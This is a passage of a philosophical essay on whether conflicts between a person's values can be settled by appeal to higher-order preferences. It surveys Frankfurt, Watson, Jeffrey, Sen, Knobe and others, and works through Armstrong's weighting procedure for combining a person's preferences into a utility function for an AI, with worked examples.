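# Metapreferences: can conflicts between values be settled by asking what people want their preferences to be?

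## What is a preference about preferences, and which conflicts might it settle?

People have preferences about their own preferences as well as about the world. The usual example is a smoker who wants to stop. She craves a cigarette, but she also wants to be healthy and wishes that she did not have the craving. The craving and the wish for health are about what happens in the world, while the wish to be rid of the craving is about one of her own wants. Philosophers call this last kind of wish a higher-order preference, or metapreference. Some people have hoped that when two of a person's wants conflict, asking which of them she wants to have might settle the matter. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of free will on wishes of this kind in 1971. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen each published a way of representing them in 1974. More recently, Stuart Armstrong, who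 works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people want), has proposed a procedure for using them to turn a person's conflicting wants into one consistent ranking.

A preference is a comparison between two things, in which a person prefers x to y. A *first-order preference* is about states of the world or the person's own actions, such as eating bacon or leaving it on the plate. A *value* is a first-order preference general and lasting enough to guide many choices, as health or honesty does for most people. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The number need not measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once derived preference from pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that social scientists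 should keep to comparisons. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility is the extent to which a person wants an outcome, so a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades has a utility function like anyone else.

A *weight* is a number that sets how much a preference counts when someone combines several. Suppose a cigarette tonight scores 10 on the smoker's craving and 0 on her concern for health, while going without scores 0 and 10. With a weight of 0.7 on the craving and 0.3 on health, the cigarette gets 7 and going without gets 3. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The scores give no reason to choose one pair of weights over the other, but a metapreference might.

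Some sets of preferences can't be represented by a utility function. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her utilities would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the classic case against holding such a cycle. Suppose she starts with A. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, and she accepts both times because she prefers what she gets. The trader then offers her A for B plus a small fee, and she accepts again, so she has A as before but has lost the fee. Anyone who wants to act for her on a single ranking has to break the cycle, and needs a reason to break it at one place rather than another.

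### What a metapreference can be about

A *metapreference* is a preference about one's own preferences: which to have, how much each should count, or how to resolve conflicts among them. A smoker's wish to be healthy is a first-order preference about her body, not a metapreference, even though it opposes her craving for cigarettes and may seem nobler. She could have that wish without any view about the craving, and she could also resent the craving for reasons unrelated to health.

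Some metapreferences concern having a desire at all. The smoker wishes her craving gone; someone else wishes that he enjoyed opera. These wishes also arise where nobody is tempted to do anything. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in a passage that the post *Stanovich on CEV* reprints, describes people who recoil at the sight of a disfigured person after a lifetime of dedication to inclusion, and who feel the reaction as alien. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should aim at what people would want on reflection.)

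Other metapreferences concern how much a desire should count. A manager may accept her ambition as part of who she is and still want it to count for less than her promises to colleagues. A person may also care how she resolves a conflict, whatever the result. Someone torn between two job offers may want to decide after a month of thought rather than on one evening's mood.

Ordinary talk does not distinguish between these. Charlie Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* offers three readings of the claim that a smoker wants to quit. She might take a pill that stopped her smoking if someone offered it. She might have certain emotions about smoking and talk in certain ways. Or, if she were training a superhuman AI, she might change its code so that it did not treat smoking as one of her real preferences. The pill would change the smoker herself, while the code edit would leave her craving intact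 but make the AI give it no weight, so she could want either without the other. For example, she might plan to take the pill tomorrow and still think that an assistant should bring her the cigarettes she asks for as long as the craving lasts. Steiner thinks the three readings fit a pattern but share no essence, since preferences are themselves only a pattern that people use to predict and describe one another. If so, it is risky to infer a metapreference from speech alone. A commenter on the Stanovich passage similarly worries that someone who reports a wish not to want cigarettes may merely believe that it is good to think smoking is bad.

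Some metapreferences, such as "I'd want to be more generous", are unconditional, but Armstrong points out in *Conditional meta-preferences* that many are conditional. A person may want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives her a very convincing argument for it, or want to stop believing in a cause if acting on it leads to disasters. In a mixed case, she wants to keep a belief even against strong evidence, but to give it up if most of her social group turns against it. A taste that varies with circumstances is still a first-order preference, as when someone prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, an example from *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. But a wish to be able to follow different tastes at different times is a metapreference, because it is about the tastes themselves.

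A conditional metapreference cannot settle a conflict until somebody decides whether its condition holds. "If it leads to disasters" is partly a question of fact, but "if the argument is convincing" depends on who has to be convinced, and when.

### Temptations, competing goods and contradictory principles

Metapreferences are more likely to settle some kinds of conflict between wants than others. In a case of *temptation*, a momentary desire conflicts with a long-term aim. Stanovich mentions a diner who orders dessert after a large meal, an hour after pledging not to. Someone in that position usually knows which desire she would rather not have.

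A musician who wants both a touring career and a daily life with her small children is in a different position. She cannot have both goods together, but she does not wish to be rid of either desire, and might think less of herself if a pill removed one. Asking which desires she wants to have therefore does not settle the conflict. Only a view about how much weight each should get, or about how to decide, could help her, and she may well not have one.

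*Principles can also contradict one another.* In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) recalls that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own good, could not be reconciled with utilitarianism, the view that she should pursue the good of all, "unless indeed by religion". Both principles apply to every action, so a person cannot avoid the conflict by following each in different situations. They also apply to what she should want to want. A convinced egoist has egoistic reasons for wanting egoism to prevail, so it is doubtful that her metapreference can settle the conflict fairly.

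The smoker's case is one of temptation, and it looks easy for reasons that have little to do with one of her preferences being about another. Several of her first-order preferences support her wish to lose the craving. She wants to be healthy, to keep her money, and to climb the stairs without stopping for breath. Even without the metapreference, those wants would still make a strong case against smoking. Few of her other preferences support the craving, and she would hardly miss it if it vanished.

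A discussion under the post *Wanting to Want* concerns Mimi, who is addicted to heroin and wishes she did not want it, and Larry, who wishes he did not have his sexual orientation. One commenter suggests that Mimi would probably be much less upset about her craving if someone invented a heroin without most of the drug's harms. The same commenter thinks Larry is mistaken, on the premise that consensual sex and romance are good unless they seriously interfere with some other really important goal. The commenter distinguishes the two cases by a judgment about drugs and love that Larry might reject. A rule that always favoured the higher-order wish would treat Mimi and Larry the same way, since each has a desire and a wish not to have it.

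### Writing the orders down

Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences", which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), gives a compact way to write such cases. Its device is a connective, "pref", that joins two sentences. Write S for "she smokes" and ¬S for "she does not smoke". The craving smoker's first-order preference is then

S pref ¬S.

As Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains, "pref" belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication, a strong form of "if … then". It takes two sentences and makes a third. Because "S pref ¬S" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref", and the smoker's wish about her craving becomes

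(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S).

She would rather prefer not to smoke than prefer to smoke. She is ranking two conditions that she herself might be in.

The two formulas do not contradict each other, and the theory of Jeffrey's earlier book *The Logic of Decision* makes it possible to check this with numbers. On that theory a sentence has a desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, each counted by how probable it is if the sentence is true:

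des(A) = Σ P(w | A) × des(w).

To prefer A to B is to give A the higher desirability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the smoker values the four possible combinations like this:

| | She smokes | She does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 5 | 2 |
| She prefers not smoking | 3 | 10 |

She is 99 percent sure that she prefers smoking, and she thinks people act on their preference about smoking nine times in ten. Smoking then has a desirability of about 5.0 and not smoking about 2.7, which is a little above 2 because abstaining would be slight evidence that the craving had gone. So she prefers smoking to not smoking (S pref ¬S). But preferring to smoke has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, while preferring not to smoke has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. So she would also rather have the preference for not smoking, or (¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S).

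Her preferences are coherent, then, but she still has to decide whether to smoke tonight. On these figures she should, since 5.0 is greater than 2.7. The 9.3 affects the decision only if she has another option that would change the craving, such as Steiner's pill. Anyone who thinks her wish about the craving should also determine whether she lights this cigarette needs a reason from outside the calculation.

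Sen came to the subject through a complaint about economics. Economists who follow the theory of revealed preference see a person choose x over y, conclude that she prefers x, and define her utility as a numerical record of that preference. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen says they expect this one ordering to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what ought to be done, and describe what she actually does. He doubted that a single ordering could do all of that. His alternative, which goes back to *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), is to rank the possible rankings of a set of actions.

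If the smoker can smoke, chew nicotine gum or go without, there are six ways to rank these actions without ties, and her *metaranking* is an order of those six rankings. Her top ranking might put going without first, then gum, then smoking. The next might put gum first and smoking still last. Her actual ranking, with smoking first, would be near the bottom. Jeffrey's formula compares two states, whereas a metaranking also shows which ranking she would settle for as second best, which is useful if she doubts that she can reach the best one. Sen applied the idea to morality, particularly to the prisoners' dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. They can avoid this outcome if they act as though they had different preferences.

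Later economists have asked whether an observer could detect metapreferences in behaviour. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) models each person as having two rankings of the same options, one from self-centred motives and one from reasoned or moral motives. An observer who sees her choose x over y can conclude that at least one ranking favours x, but not which one. The model also assumes that a person whose two rankings strictly oppose each other chooses both options. This simplifies the algebra but excludes the smoker, who cannot both light the cigarette and not light it. Since both rankings are of options, the model's "meta-preference" is closer to a moral first-order preference than to a wish about one's wants.

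*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) stays closer to the everyday idea. It begins with Ji asking his wife why she didn't just tell him to do the dishes. She answers, "Because you should want to do it." In Ji's model, an evaluator values a choice both for its outcome and for revealing that the chooser prefers that outcome to every other available one. An earlier version, *Preference over preferences*, explains that preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it. In the smoker's case, if there are no cigarettes in the house, she gets the outcome she wants, an evening without smoking. If she leaves a full packet untouched on the table, she gets the same outcome and also shows that she prefers it. Throwing the packet away makes that outcome more secure, but she loses the chance to make the better choice of leaving the cigarettes alone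 when she could smoke them.

All these notations can record that a person's levels of preference disagree, and none of them has a rule for what should happen then. Adding levels does not supply one. Stanovich imagines a smoker, John, who would prefer to prefer not to smoke, and asks how John ranks that preference against the preference for smoking itself. John may rank it higher:

[(¬S pref S) pref (S pref ¬S)] pref (S pref ¬S).

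If John ranks his wish not to want to smoke above his preference for smoking, Stanovich says that this third-order judgment has ratified the second-order one, and expects it to push John towards a doctor or a programme for quitting. But John may instead prefer smoking to having that wish. He still wishes he did not want to smoke, though over time the wish may fade. He has the same craving and the same wish in both cases, but his third-order judgment favours the wish in one and smoking in the other. Anyone who wants to settle conflicts by consulting metapreferences therefore has to explain what makes the higher level decisive when the levels disagree, which the formulas leave open.

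## Why should the higher-order preference win?

Most people who hear about the craving smoker side with her wish to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt gave the best-known explanation of why they might be right in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argues that a person can make one of her desires more truly her own by wanting to act on it. The essay contains no rule for settling conflicts between values, but if Frankfurt is right, anyone who acts on her behalf has some reason to follow that desire and disregard the opposing one.

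### Frankfurt's addicts

The theory starts from people's ordinary ability to detach themselves from what is going on in their minds, observe it, and approve or disapprove of what they notice themselves feeling, which Frankfurt (2005) describes in his Tanner Lectures. He thinks human beings are probably the only creatures who can do this. In 1971 he was interested in one use of this ability, which is to form a wish that a particular desire should lead one to act.

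Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's *will*. A *second-order volition* is the wish that a certain desire be one's will, which is more than wanting to have the desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to crave the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he might even arrange things so that he couldn't take it if the craving came. He doesn't want the craving to become his will. A second-order volition also requires that the person already have the desire in question. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, for example, must already have some desire to concentrate.

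Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physiological condition and will all take the drug whatever they think about it. The *unwilling addict* wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition favours refraining. Both desires are literally his, but on Frankfurt's account the volition makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and distances him from the craving. He can therefore say without absurdity that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The *wanton* may have the same two desires and may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt also classes young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons. The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. He could not have resisted the craving, so his will is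 not free, but he takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt's theory implies little about which desire is better, as the willing addict shows. His second-order volition favours the drug and the unwilling addict's opposes it, yet each has made a desire his own. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and that they need not express any moral view. So he never claimed that higher-order preferences are wiser than the desires they concern. Someone who wants higher-order preferences to settle conflicts must argue that the desires a person has made her own, in Frankfurt's sense, ought to prevail even if she adopted them carelessly. That may be a good argument for letting people run their own lives, but it assumes that a higher-order preference really does make a desire someone's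 own.

If the smoker needs a second-order volition to take sides between her first-order desires, she might seem to need a third-order one to take sides about the volition, and so on. Frankfurt writes that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thinks a person can stop without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a desire, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate can properly reply that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Frankfurt thinks it matters little whether we say that he has an endless series of confirming desires or that his commitment has made the further questions pointless.

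This answer works for people who have conflicting desires but are sure which one they want to act on, such as the unwilling addict. It does not help John, the smoker in Stanovich's example, who wishes he did not want to smoke but prefers smoking to having that wish. Because John has reservations, he has not made the decisive commitment that the answer requires. Frankfurt accepts that second-order desires can conflict too, and that someone with a severe conflict among them may have no second-order volition at all.

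### Watson's objection

Four years later, Watson (1975) asked in *Free Agency* whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. The wanton addict does not care which of his first-order desires wins. It seems equally possible to have two conflicting wishes about one's desires and not care which of those wins. Watson argues that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special status.

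Suppose a smoker's craving pulls her towards a cigarette with a strength of 7, and her concern for her health pulls her away with a strength of 5. She also wants her concern for health to be what moves her. If this wish has a strength of 3 and is added to the side of health, she refuses the cigarette, by 8 to 7. If it has a strength of 1, she smokes, by 7 to 6. In both cases the wish counts only by its strength, like any other desire. For it to win both times, we would have to add a rule that a higher-order desire beats any lower-order one, and that rule is what needs defending.

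Watson does not think that decisive commitment gives a person a non-arbitrary place to stop in the hierarchy of desires. If "decisive" only means that she refuses to go any higher, then stopping is arbitrary, since she could have refused one level earlier or later. Deciding that no question remains is also different from having answered it. A juror who is tired of deliberating can decide that the case is closed, but the defendant may still be innocent. Perhaps by commitment Frankfurt means an act by which a person takes a stand. But then taking a stand is what settles the conflict, and it need not be about desires. A smoker can commit herself to not smoking, which is a first-order commitment because it is to a course of action, and the higher levels are no longer needed.

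His own account begins with such commitments. Following Plato, he distinguishes *valuing* something, which involves judging it good, from merely *desiring* it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, without either of them seeing any good in the act. Two men who give up sex may also differ in whether they value it. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him but still regards giving up sex as a real loss, so he gives his desire some weight but thinks other considerations outweigh it. The other believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing, so he gives his desire a weight of zero.

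Watson defines a person's *valuational system* as the set of considerations which, together with her factual beliefs, yield her all-things-considered judgments about what to do. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that actually move her. She acts unfreely when the two conflict and she does what she judges not worth doing. Such conflicts can arise without second-order desires. When people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they would like to act on. The smoker's reasons for concluding that she shouldn't smoke are also reasons for her to want the craving to have no effect. On this view, her judgment about smoking produces the second-order volition.

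Giving metapreferences a weight of their own can mean counting the same value twice. Suppose the smoker learns that cigarettes are harmless and free. If her wish to be rid of the craving then disappears, it depended on her concern for health and money, which would already have been counted. If the wish survives because she hates to depend on anything, it rests on a different value, independence, which could be weighed directly. If a wish could survive the loss of every such value, it would look more like a quirk than a judgment about her other wants, and it's hard to see why it should overrule them.

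Watson still has to explain why evaluations should have an authority that other desires lack. He answers that a person's values make up the point of view from which she judges anything. She can reject one of them only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left and would cease to be an agent. The regress ends there because she has no further point of view from which to judge her values, which is a better reason for stopping than fatigue. But it follows only that a person must have some values, not that any particular one deserves to win. Watson also allows that a point of view can contain conflicts its owner cannot resolve, so he has no answer for the musician who values both her tours and her evenings with her children.

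Watson's account also has trouble with where values come from. In the introduction to the 1982 volume, he objects that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He adds in a footnote that the same objection applies to his own account, since conditioning can instil values as well as volitions.

People also stand behind some desires that are not among their values. Some philosophers hold that all of a person's desires give her reasons to act. Others say that only her values do, so as to exclude desires that feel alien to her. The problem with this restriction, as Donald Hubin points out in *Desires, Whims and Values*, is that it implies people have no reason to act on innocent whims. A woman might walk home by the river just because she feels like it, without judging that route to be better, and that is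 surely reason enough. Watson himself later conceded, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that someone can wholly embrace a course of action that she does not judge best. If so, we can't reliably infer what a person identifies with from what she judges good, or the reverse.

### Ending the regress without another level

Frankfurt accepted part of the criticism and stopped relying on orders of desire alone. Bas Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt introduced the ideas of wholeheartedness and satisfaction to deal with the regress of ever higher-order desires. It remains doubtful how far this succeeded.

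*Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares the problem of when to stop reflecting on one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the result forever, but she has good reason to stop once she is confident of the answer and expects any further check to agree with it. A person who identifies with a desire wholeheartedly is supposed to be in a similar position, because she expects that further reflection would not change her mind.

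The comparison only partly works. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone is confident of it, and repeated checks are useful because they tend to find it. When a person asks whether to side with one of her desires, it is unclear what could make her answer correct, apart from her own later attitudes. Her confidence then amounts to a prediction that she won't change her mind, and a fanatic can correctly predict the same about himself.

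In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt tried to do without any further act of endorsement. He now held that a person identifies with a desire if she is *satisfied* with it, meaning that she has no tendency to change her condition. This ends the regress because satisfaction is the absence of a restless attitude, not an additional attitude that might itself need endorsing. But people can lack any tendency to change for bad reasons. Someone who is severely depressed may have stopped wanting her life to be different, and it would be odd to conclude that she identifies with her despair. Frankfurt replied that satisfaction must arise from the person's understanding of how things are with her. That excludes mere numbness, but a depressed person may understand her situation quite well and still have no energy to object to it.

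By this stage, identification also required less than approval. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the later Frankfurt takes it to mean acceptance, so a person can identify with a desire that she does not endorse or that she considers trivial. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends him by arguing that critics who say his work lacks a normative foundation often overlook his aim, which was to explain how someone can avoid being passive about what she cares about. That defense is fair, but it leaves his later theory less useful for settling conflicts, because we can know that a person accepts a desire without knowing how much it should count against another that she also accepts.

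Michael Bratman's *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (2009, first published in 1996) takes up Frankfurt's claim that identification is fundamental to any philosophy of mind and action. Bratman proposes that to identify with a desire is, at bottom, to decide to treat it as a reason, and then to treat it as one when deliberating and planning. He later developed this into an account of *policies*, which are general and lasting intentions about what to count as a reason. The smoker might have a policy of never treating her craving as a reason. She still feels it, and may wish it gone, but she doesn't count it as a reason when she plans her evening. Steiner imagined her making a similar change to an AI's code, which left the craving in place but removed its weight.

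Policies have a better claim to authority than isolated wishes do. A policy coordinates what a person does on Monday with what she does on Friday, and it lets her make plans that her moods won't undo. Its authority comes from this role, so a wish of the second or even the fifth order that didn't play the role would lack that authority. Bratman thus explains why people might reasonably defer to certain attitudes that happen to be about their desires. But his explanation doesn't depend on what the policy favours, so it applies equally to a man's stable and well-coordinated policy of treating every insult to his family as a reason for revenge.

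The philosopher David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. The thoughtful addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. If he wishes he desired a sober life, he values sobriety, even if he feels no desire for it. This view is simpler than Watson's because it needs only desires, not a separate faculty of judging things good.

It also gives a reason for stopping at the second order. If valuing is desiring to desire, then someone who desires to desire to desire a thing wants to value it, and people can want to value things they don't yet value. A man raised to admire only wealth may wish he valued friendship for its own sake, but notice that he doesn't yet want to want it. A theory that defined valuing as a third-order desire would wrongly imply that he already values friendship. A theory that always used the highest order available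 would change its account of what he values whenever he thought of a further question about his own desires.

But Lewis was explaining what valuing is, and his theory doesn't imply that a person's actual second-order desires should win. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". The smoker's present wish about her craving is therefore at most a clue to what is valuable. What is valuable also depends on who "we" are and which conditions are ideal, two of the questions that Lewis says his definition raises. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to the theory that being good means being something we desire to desire, because a person can know she desires to desire a thing and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers no longer agree that this argument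 refutes such definitions, but people do seem able to ask Moore's question, and two cases show why they might need to.

### Harriet and Huckleberry Finn

Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not. Almost everyone will say that her wish should prevail. The wish is a metapreference, she identifies with it in Frankfurt's sense, and she presumably also judges cruelty to be bad. All the theories discussed so far can explain the verdict, so Harriet's case does not help us choose between them.

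Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel, is in a different position. He has been travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near a town from which Jim could reach the free states, Jim talks about buying his wife and, if their owner won't sell his children, getting someone to steal them. Huck is appalled. The adults around him have taught him that slaves are property, and he thinks that by helping Jim he is robbing a woman who never did him any harm. He paddles off to report Jim, but when two armed men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't give Jim away. He tells them that the man is white, and lets them believe that there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he is ashamed because he believes he has done wrong, and he concludes that it is no use for someone with his upbringing to try to learn to do right.

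Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among philosophers with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). He describes it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately wins. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), call it *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgment, and it is inverse when the act is right. They argue that Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim, even though he thinks he has been weak.

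Huck's main judgment is about what he ought to do, but he also has a preference about his preferences. He regrets being a boy who cannot bring himself to do right, and he would presumably have been glad to feel less for Jim that afternoon. So his higher-order attitude opposes his sympathy, as Harriet's opposes her malice. If the higher-order attitude always won, Harriet would suppress her malice, but Huck would hand Jim to the men with guns.

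Huck is an awkward case for Watson as well. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles she would state, in a cool and honest moment, as definitive of a good and defensible life. Asked in such a moment, Huck would have said that it is wrong to help a slave escape. By that test, his conscience belongs to his values and his sympathy does not. Watson does say that acculturated attitudes need not be values, since a man who has learned to recoil from divorce may keep the aversion after he stops seeing any justification for it. But that doesn't rule out Huck's conscience, because Huck still thinks it is justified.

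The verdicts must therefore depend on the content of the preferences rather than their level, since Harriet desires someone's suffering while Huck's desire would spare Jim a return to slavery. Joshua Knobe (2024) tests this explanation in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* by keeping the content of a desire fixed and swapping the levels. In his first story, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she did not, and most people feel that the craving isn't part of her true self. In the reversed version, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. She rejects the aversion as firmly as she rejected the craving, yet people tend to regard it as part of who she really is. Knobe reports that research in experimental philosophy, which surveys how people respond to such stories, has generally found that respondents assign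 to a person's true self whatever draws that person towards something the respondents consider good.

Knobe also describes a case where the content of the desires is neutral. Sandra, a student, longs to study subject A and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she ought to concentrate on subject B. She wants to stop wanting to study A. Knobe says most people locate her true self in the unreflective desire. If being higher-order gave a preference any weight by itself, one would expect to see that in a case like this, where the content of the desires doesn't influence people's judgments.

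Knobe's surveys are limited evidence because they concern which desire belongs to the true self. Someone can think Sandra's real love is A and still think she should study B because she needs a job. The neutral story also isn't wholly neutral, since reading late into the night suggests a deep and lasting interest in A, while the reader learns nothing about Sandra's reasons for preferring B. If she had reflected for years and the longing for A had begun last week, people might well answer differently. Still, Frankfurt's supporters can't easily dismiss the two heroin stories. The addict was their own best example, and it seems to have persuaded readers partly because they already thought heroin was bad.

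The comparison between Harriet and Huck also doesn't show that spontaneous feelings are more trustworthy than principles. Suppose a father holds his screaming daughter still while a nurse vaccinates her. He feels a strong urge to push the nurse away, and he wishes the urge would stop. His urge comes from sympathy, just as Huck's does, but nearly everyone will side with his wish. People judge the two cases differently because the vaccination is good for the child and slavery is terrible for Jim.

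Another explanation refers only to the person's own attitudes. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that people deserve more credit or blame for an action when its motives are better integrated with the rest of their personality. T. M. Scanlon similarly notes that a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she chose it freely. Huck's sympathy fits well with his friendship for Jim and with much else that he does on the river, while his principles about property are a lesson he has memorised. Harriet's malice is presumably out of character. Integration would then favour the kinder attitude in both cases, without relying on any view about cruelty or slavery.

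But this depends on what else is true of Harriet. Suppose she has been spiteful all her life, her friendships and pastimes all revolve around other people's humiliation, and one evening, after a film, she wishes for the first time that she were different. Her spite is far better integrated than this wish, yet most people would still hope the wish wins. Integration may be a good measure of what is characteristic of a person, and it may be the best one available if we consider only her attitudes. But the content of the preferences better fits people's judgments about which one should win.

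### What the higher order adds

Metapreferences are still worth consulting because they can provide an answer that first-order preferences do not. If the musician prefers, after some thought, that her work count for less than her family, and nobody else is worse off for it, a friend helping her decide has a good reason to use that preference and no obvious reason to use anything else. The preference is useful because it is about the question she faces, so a preference about something else would not help her, however high its order.

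A person's wish about her desires also gives her a reason to change them, as the smoker's wish gave her a reason to take the pill. And it can be evidence about her values. People often want to be rid of a desire before they can say what is wrong with it, and the wish may then be the only sign of a value they have not yet put into words. Like other evidence, it can mislead, and someone who later learns what the wish was based on should rely on that instead.

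None of this shows that a metapreference should defeat a first-order preference merely because it is of higher order. If it should win, the reason must be what it favours, how it came about, or how much of the person's life supports it. The first reason is the most persuasive in the cases above, but it is also the one that a method based on asking people what they want is least able to use. Readers who side with Huck's sympathy rely on their own conviction that slavery is wrong, while his neighbours would have sided with his conscience just as confidently. Huck doesn't hold the readers' conviction as a principle, and asking him that afternoon what he wanted to want would not have revealed it, however often he was asked. His only inclination in line with it was a feeling for Jim that he wished he didn't have.

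## How would a procedure combine preferences and metapreferences?

Frankfurt and Watson could argue about whether higher-order preferences have authority without specifying how much weight such a preference should get. Someone who programs an AI to act for a person has to specify the weight, because the program must calculate what to do. Stuart Armstrong proposed a calculation in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) and published a revised plan in a research agenda the next year. Both describe a *synthesis* of one person's conflicting preferences into a utility function that an AI could pursue. Neither deals with conflicts between people, which Armstrong considers the easier problem.

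### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong's main example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI could pursue two goals on her behalf. The bacon goal scores 1 if she always indulges and 0 if she never does, and the slimness goal is scored the opposite way. Armstrong uses "value" broadly, for any statement about what she wants that she might agree with. This includes both "I like eating bacon" and metapreferences such as "short-term values are less important".

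The AI estimates two things about each value. Its *weight*, w(v), is how much she accepts the statement, and it can't be negative. Someone who hates pain has a positive weight on "pain is to be avoided", and a weight of zero means either that she has no opinion or that she has considered the statement and rejected it. The value's *endorsement* of something else, θ(v, x), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far v approves or disapproves of x, which can be a goal or another value. A goal's final weight is the sum, over all her values, of weight times endorsement:

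weight of goal R = Σ w(v) × θ(v, R).

Armstrong suggests a scale from 0 to 100 for the weights but gives no figures for the bacon example. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1 she accepts "I like eating bacon" at 0.6 and "I want to keep slim" at 0.3, and that each value fully endorses its own goal. The AI then maximises 0.6 × bacon + 0.3 × slimness. Always eating bacon scores 0.6 and never eating it scores 0.3, so the AI lets her eat it.

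A person can also hold a value that counts against a goal, and Armstrong separates two ways of doing so. Suppose she accepts "I'm not worried about my weight" at 0.5, and that this value has an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The sum for slimness is now 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. An AI that maximised −0.2 × slimness would try to fatten her, although all she said was that she didn't mind. Armstrong therefore stops the sum at zero:

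weight of goal R = max(0, Σ w(v) × θ(v, R)).

If she had said "I want to be fat", that value would have endorsed the opposite goal, which the procedure lists separately. The opposite goal would get 0.5 and slimness 0.3, so the AI would have a reason to feed her. In a comment under *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong adds that "I don't want to care about my weight" unendorses both being thin and being fat. Similarly, the craving smoker's wish to be rid of her craving takes weight away from smoking, but it doesn't give her an aversion to cigarettes that an AI should try to satisfy.

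The weights in these formulas can differ from the ones she has today. Armstrong adds the option of liposuction, which would let her eat bacon and be slim, and supposes that she has never thought about it. She will come to oppose it if someone's description begins "lazy people can cheat by...", but not if it begins "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong would use the average weight she would give the value across possible futures in which she forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI, with nearer days counting for more. With his suggested discount of 0.999 a day, her opinion a year from now counts about 69 percent as much as her opinion tomorrow. The average depends on which futures qualify, and Armstrong admits that he has not defined them, though he calls doing so vitally important. In the liposuction case, someone who included more futures with the "lazy" description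 than with the "efficient" one would have decided the matter for her.

### Values that act on other values

A metapreference enters the calculation as a value that endorses or unendorses other values. If those refer back to it, directly or through a chain, the AI can't work out any of the weights first. Armstrong mentions more sophisticated tools for circular reasoning but chooses a simple device, and warns readers that the mathematics contains no real insight. He assumes that no value endorses itself, and then puts all the values in some order. The first keeps its own weight. Each later value gets an adjusted weight, w′, from its own weight and the endorsements of the values before it:

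w′(v) = max(0, w(v) + Σ w′(u) × θ(u, v)),

where the sum covers every value u that comes earlier than v. Since influence only runs forwards along the order, no circle can form. Any particular order would favour the values near its front, so Armstrong repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results. The averages then replace the original weights in the formula for goals.

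Suppose the bacon lover also accepts "short-term values are less important" with a weight of 0.4, and that this metapreference has an endorsement of −1 for her liking for bacon. The three values can be ordered in six ways. In three of these orders, the metapreference comes before the liking for bacon and lowers it to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the other three, it comes too late to change the liking from 0.6. The liking for bacon therefore averages 0.4, which is still more than the value of slimness, since nothing acts on that value and it stays at 0.3 in every order.

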